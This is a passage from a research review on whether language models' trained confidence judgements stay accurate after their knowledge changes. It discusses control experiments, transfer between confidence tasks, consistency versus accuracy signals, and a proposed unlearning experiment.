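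As a control, they copied each question's confidence from an early version and reused it for the later ones. The copied values used no information from the later versions, but across all the trivia questions their AUROC was still 0.83 to 0.84. Successive versions mostly know the same facts, so confidence copied from an early version can still predict what a later one knows.

The researchers therefore tested confidence on questions that one version got right and another got wrong, much as Ashuach and colleagues did with different models. Confidence that follows knowledge should be higher for the version with the right answer. Copied confidence can't do this, because it is the same for both versions. The researchers also had an early version rate the later versions' answers, as a control to find out how much the early version's knowledge could explain. The table gives the share of cases in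 which the right answer got the higher confidence, calculated from the published scores, with ties counting as half. Gained and lost answers have equal weight, so always favouring the later version would score 50%.

| Model | Judgement trained on early versions | Early version rates the later answers | Judgement trained on the tested versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 66.7% | 65.9% | 69.0% |
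| Marin 8B | 61.4% | 65.9% | 67.5% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 64.3% | 64.5% | 69.2% |

The old judgement did better than chance, but no better overall than an early version rating the same answers. An early version may do this well by recognising right answers it wouldn't have produced itself, so the results are poor evidence that the judgement detected the later model's knowledge. Asking for confidence before giving any answer would remove this explanation. Training on several early versions instead of one improved the results slightly, which supports Fu and colleagues' use of saved versions.

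Wang, Hofweber and colleagues also tried to train a judgement that would work on one version of a model and fail on another, using real labels for the first version and random labels for the second. The judgement usually became poor on the second version but was just as good on the first. Many different judgements can therefore fit one version equally well, including some that will fail when the model changes.

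### An existing signal or a new predictor

Whether a model's trained confidence stays accurate after its knowledge changes may depend on what the training does. Training could teach the model to report a signal of uncertainty that it already has, and that signal might change automatically when the model learns a fact. It could instead build a new predictor from the model's past successes and failures, and that predictor would go out of date when the model learned something new.

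*Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, argues for the latent-signal hypothesis that models already contain some structure for judging the uncertainty of their answers, and that later training connects this structure to their reports and decisions. If so, a model's stated confidence should partly match the uncertainty of its answers even before special training. Training on one kind of judgement should improve others, and with training, confidence reports should become more informative about answer uncertainty. Changing the relevant internal activity should also change the reports.

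The study found all of these effects in Llama-3.1-8B. It compared the model's stated confidence with how widely the model spread its probability over the answer options when it answered the same question separately. It also used a Delegate Game, in which the model chooses whether to answer a question or hand it over. Training on these choices improved the model's confidence reports, although the labels were only "answer" or "delegate". When the researchers changed the model's internal activity along directions linked to confidence, the reports changed while accuracy stayed mostly the same.

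An earlier study, *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025), used its own Delegate Game, designed to discourage models from judging difficulty by surface features. After controlling for such features, it found that delegation decisions were usually more closely related to answer uncertainty than stated confidence was. Transfer from delegation to confidence reports is therefore fairly good evidence of a shared signal. But the ICML study compared reports with answer uncertainty without changing any facts, so it doesn't show whether the reports would follow a change in knowledge.

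In *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) found less transfer. They trained GPT-4.1-mini either to rate its confidence in an answer or to choose which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly. They based the training targets on how often the model's sampled answers agreed. The table shows the AUROC of the model's confidence ratings on subjects outside the training data.

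| Test | Before training | Trained on ratings | Trained on comparisons | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| MetaMedQA (medicine) | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| LegalBench (law) | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

Training on ratings carried over to new subjects, but training on comparisons did not improve the ratings. Training on ratings didn't reliably improve comparisons either, although on medical questions the rate at which the model chose the question it would get right rose from 66% to 74%. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the model learns two distinct routines. Both routines could still use the same signal, because a model might need separate practice to turn that signal into a number and into a choice. Delegating a question is closer to rating it than comparing two questions is, which may explain why the ICML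 study found transfer.

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, report evidence for both an existing signal and a new predictor. They trained ten models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. They then compared the predictions with accuracy and with output consistency:

consistency = 1 − H / ln M

H is the entropy of the model's answer probabilities and M is the number of options. A model that always picks the same option has a consistency of 1, even if that option is wrong.

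After training on medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions on new medical topics had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The model was often confident when it reliably chose the same wrong answer. In arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, the correlation was 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. Across models and datasets, predictions followed accuracy on questions similar to the training questions and consistency on less similar ones. The link with consistency also appeared earlier in training. When the researchers read the predictions from the middle of the network, this link remained, but the link with accuracy mostly disappeared.

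This suggests that training quickly gives a model access to an existing signal of how consistent its answers are, then slowly adds a record of how well it does on particular kinds of question. The consistency signal should carry over to new facts better than the record does, because learning a fact usually concentrates probability on one answer. But the signal could fail after an update that makes the model equally sure of everything, as ordinary fine-tuning on trivia may have done to Qwen2.5-7B.

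Fu and colleagues' trained judgement, J, also partly follows how consistent the model's answers are. For 1,149 questions, all 16 of the model's sampled answers were wrong. On these questions, J averaged 0.41 when no single answer made up more than a fifth of the samples, and 0.81 when one made up more than four-fifths.

The same judgement responds strongly to familiarity cues. Putting unrelated words before a question lowered the average J from 0.60 to 0.18, while related words raised it to 0.67. Related sentences containing false information raised it to 0.77, even though accuracy fell by about a point. Fu and colleagues did not run these tests on the original model, so the sensitivity may predate their training of the judgement.

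### Changing facts after training the judgement

To test whether a trained judgement follows knowledge, researchers would have to train it on one set of facts, freeze it, and then change which other facts the model knows. No published experiment seems to have done this with facts the researchers chose. Park and colleagues came close when they applied ESMA to invented facts, but they taught the facts before they trained the judgement. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues used the right order but relied on whatever their models learned or forgot during pretraining.

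Invented facts would give researchers closer control. After training the judgement and holding it fixed, they could use the same three groups that would test ESMA for question recognition: facts taught with answers, facts shown without answers and facts left out. They could also teach a fourth group before training the judgement and remove it afterwards. The unlearning method should be one that, unlike ReVa, doesn't train the model to refuse. The table shows how the probability of "yes" should change under different explanations of what the judgement detects.

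| Group of facts | Whether the model has the answer | Familiarity of the question | How much training the model has had | General difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taught with answers | Rises | Rises | Rises | No change |
| Shown without answers | No change | Rises | Rises | No change |
| Left out | No change | No change | Rises | No change |
| Removed by unlearning | Falls | Little change | Rises | No change |

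A model that was never taught the facts would show how far confidence should fall after unlearning. The probability of "yes" should also rise more for taught facts that the model learned than for those it didn't.
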